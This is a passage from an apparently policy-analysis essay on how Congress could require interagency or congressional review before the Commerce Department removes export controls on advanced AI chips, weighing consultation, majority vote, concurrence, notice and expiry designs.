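Congress could limit delay by giving the departments a deadline to review removals. Executive Order 12981 already gives them 30 days to review a licence and treats silence as consent. Most of the delay in the bill comes from the two-year freeze, not from the vote. The waiting period Congress imposed for computers in 1997 delayed the increases that presidents announced through 2002 but stopped none of them.

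Speed also matters less for removals than for new controls. If BIS learns that a Chinese weapons programme is buying a chip, a month's delay could let thousands more through, while a month's delay in loosening a threshold that has become too strict mostly means lost sales. A review requirement could therefore apply only to removals, leaving BIS free to add controls at once. But the list would tend to grow, since items would be easier to add than to remove. Officials might also hesitate to add an item if they knew they would need three other departments' agreement to remove it.

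### The President, Commerce and the risk of a block

Critics on the right objected that the House bill took power from Trump. The activist Laura Loomer wrote that it "yanks control of advanced AI chip exports away from President Trump" and gives Congress a veto, according to Newsmax. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post making a similar complaint. Loomer also warned that a Democratic House could approve sales to China.

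That last fear is mistaken, because the bill lets Congress block a licence but not grant one. The President could also veto a resolution blocking a licence, so Congress would not have a veto in the usual sense. The resolution must go to the President because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by votes that bypass the President.

The constitutional argument for leaving the matter to the President is also weaker than it may sound. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and presidents control dual-use exports mainly under statutes such as ECRA. Congress can attach conditions to the power it delegates. The practical argument is stronger. A president negotiating with China needs to make promises that other governments believe, and an offer to remove a control is less useful in a negotiation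 if it depends on a committee vote. Supporters of review would answer that they want such promises to be harder to make.

Interagency review raises fewer constitutional problems than review by Congress, since the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy all work for the President. If one of them refuses, the President can pressure or replace that secretary. Requiring their agreement would therefore restrain Commerce far more than it would restrain the White House.

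There is also a case for giving the decision to one department. If Commerce removes a chip from the list and China uses it to train a weapons system, Congress can hold the Commerce Secretary responsible. After a committee vote, each member could blame the others. But the current arrangement has not made responsibility very clear. BIS attributed its November 2026 rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the Treasury Secretary blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed. Publishing each department's view would make it easier to hold Commerce responsible, because it would show what Commerce had heard before it decided.

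The wording of a bill would determine whether one department could block a removal. If every department had to agree, Energy could keep an obsolete control in place for reasons that had little to do with energy. Under a majority vote, it could not do so on its own. A single department can already block new restrictions. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce apparently held up one that at least three other departments wanted.

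### What outdated controls cost

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted in 1998 to return satellites to the munitions list warns Congress against repeating what he now considers a mistake. He accepts that keeping technology from China's military was the right aim. But he argues that the restrictions led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts, and that the new chip bills could similarly push customers towards Chinese chips. He adds that customers who have invested in another system are hard to win back.

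Economic critics made similar points about the GAIN AI Act. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back On Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reports the administration's view that a right of first refusal would burden foreign buyers and drive them to other suppliers. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the bill covers even older AI chips. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, from the think tank Brookings, argues that the bill could weaken the U.S. lead in AI that it was meant to protect.

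The satellite comparison has some force, but the evidence on lost sales was always inconclusive, and U.S. chipmakers face weaker foreign competition than U.S. satellite makers did. European companies could already build good communications satellites in 1999. In 2026 no foreign company outside China sells a full alternative to Nvidia's best chips, and China's manufacturers have struggled to make enough of their own.

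The Townhall article also cites Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This increase of up to 90 per cent should worry Nvidia, but American controls did not necessarily cause it. BIS approved hundreds of thousands of H200s during those months, but few arrived, partly because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese chips. Looser American rules would not have changed that policy.

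Industry warnings about cost also deserve checking before Congress relies on them. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking methods in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to run software that can track where the processors are. A determined smuggler could still defeat software tracking, but Nvidia evidently considers it feasible enough to require of these customers.

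These costs are a reason to review controls regularly, but they are a reason to let one department review them alone only if the other departments would reject removals that deserved to go ahead. The record does not suggest that they would, since the Defense Department agreed to every increase in the computer threshold and eventually to the transfer of satellites.

### Ways to write the requirement

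The mildest design would leave the decision to Commerce but require a written record. Before removing an item, Commerce would ask Defense, State, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence for their views and give them 30 days to reply. Each reply would have to answer set questions, such as which products would leave the list, who could buy them and whether other countries sell equivalents. Commerce would then publish the replies, except for classified parts, with the rule. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a bare statement that consultation took place, like the one in Energy's 2025 nuclear determination.

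Under this design, Commerce could still delete 3A090 over Defense's objection, but it would have to hear the objection first. The President could also order the deletion, but the objection would be in writing when Congress asked about it. This design fits the evidence best because past failures came more often from not finding out relevant facts than from a sensible department lacking a vote.

A majority vote would give the departments real power over removals. If Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each had one vote, a removal would need three, so Commerce would have to persuade two other departments. Defense could not block a removal alone, but it could with one other department, because a tie would keep the control in place. This would guard against a department captured by industry. It would work better for disputes over facts than for a deal the President had already announced, since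 four officials who serve the same president may well vote the same way.

Concurrence, the rule for nuclear technology and the munitions list, goes further. If Congress required Defense's concurrence to delete 3A090, the President would need the defense secretary's signature. A secretary who disagreed could refuse, forcing the President to either drop the deletion or accept the secretary's public resignation. This makes concurrence the strongest protection for decisions with large and permanent consequences. But it is too burdensome for the many routine changes BIS makes to the list, so Congress would have to define which removals were serious enough to require it.

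Notice to Congress works only if it comes early, and ECRA allows it to come as late as the morning of publication. A 30-day wait, like the one for the munitions list, would let the armed services committees question Defense officials before any chips were exported. The trigger also matters, because the AI OVERWATCH Act requires notice of licences. If BIS deleted 3A090 and chips could go to Malaysia without a licence, Congress would get no further notice of those sales under the act.

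Congress could set expiry dates on controls or on relaxations of them. If controls lapse unless BIS renews them, outdated thresholds cannot stay in force just because nobody revisits them, but an item can also leave the list without any review because nobody acted. The 18-month ban on the most powerful chips has this weakness. If the President signed it in December 2026, it would end in June 2028 unless Congress extended it, although the licence requirement would continue. Congress could instead make relaxations expire. BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule had an end date, so the government had to decide again whether to continue it. Similarly, a chip decontrolled for a year would come back under control unless the departments reviewed what buyers had done with it. This would achieve little for model weights, because a foreign company would need to obtain only one copy before the relaxation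 expired.

Under any design, the wording would affect whether the requirement could be enforced. Courts would probably not enforce ECRA's "in consultation with" against a finished rule. A provision that no removal "may take effect until" the departments have replied would be much harder to ignore. Congress would also have to apply this provision to the President and to steps that free items from controls without changing the list, such as broad licence exceptions and promises not to enforce, and it would have to allow someone to sue.
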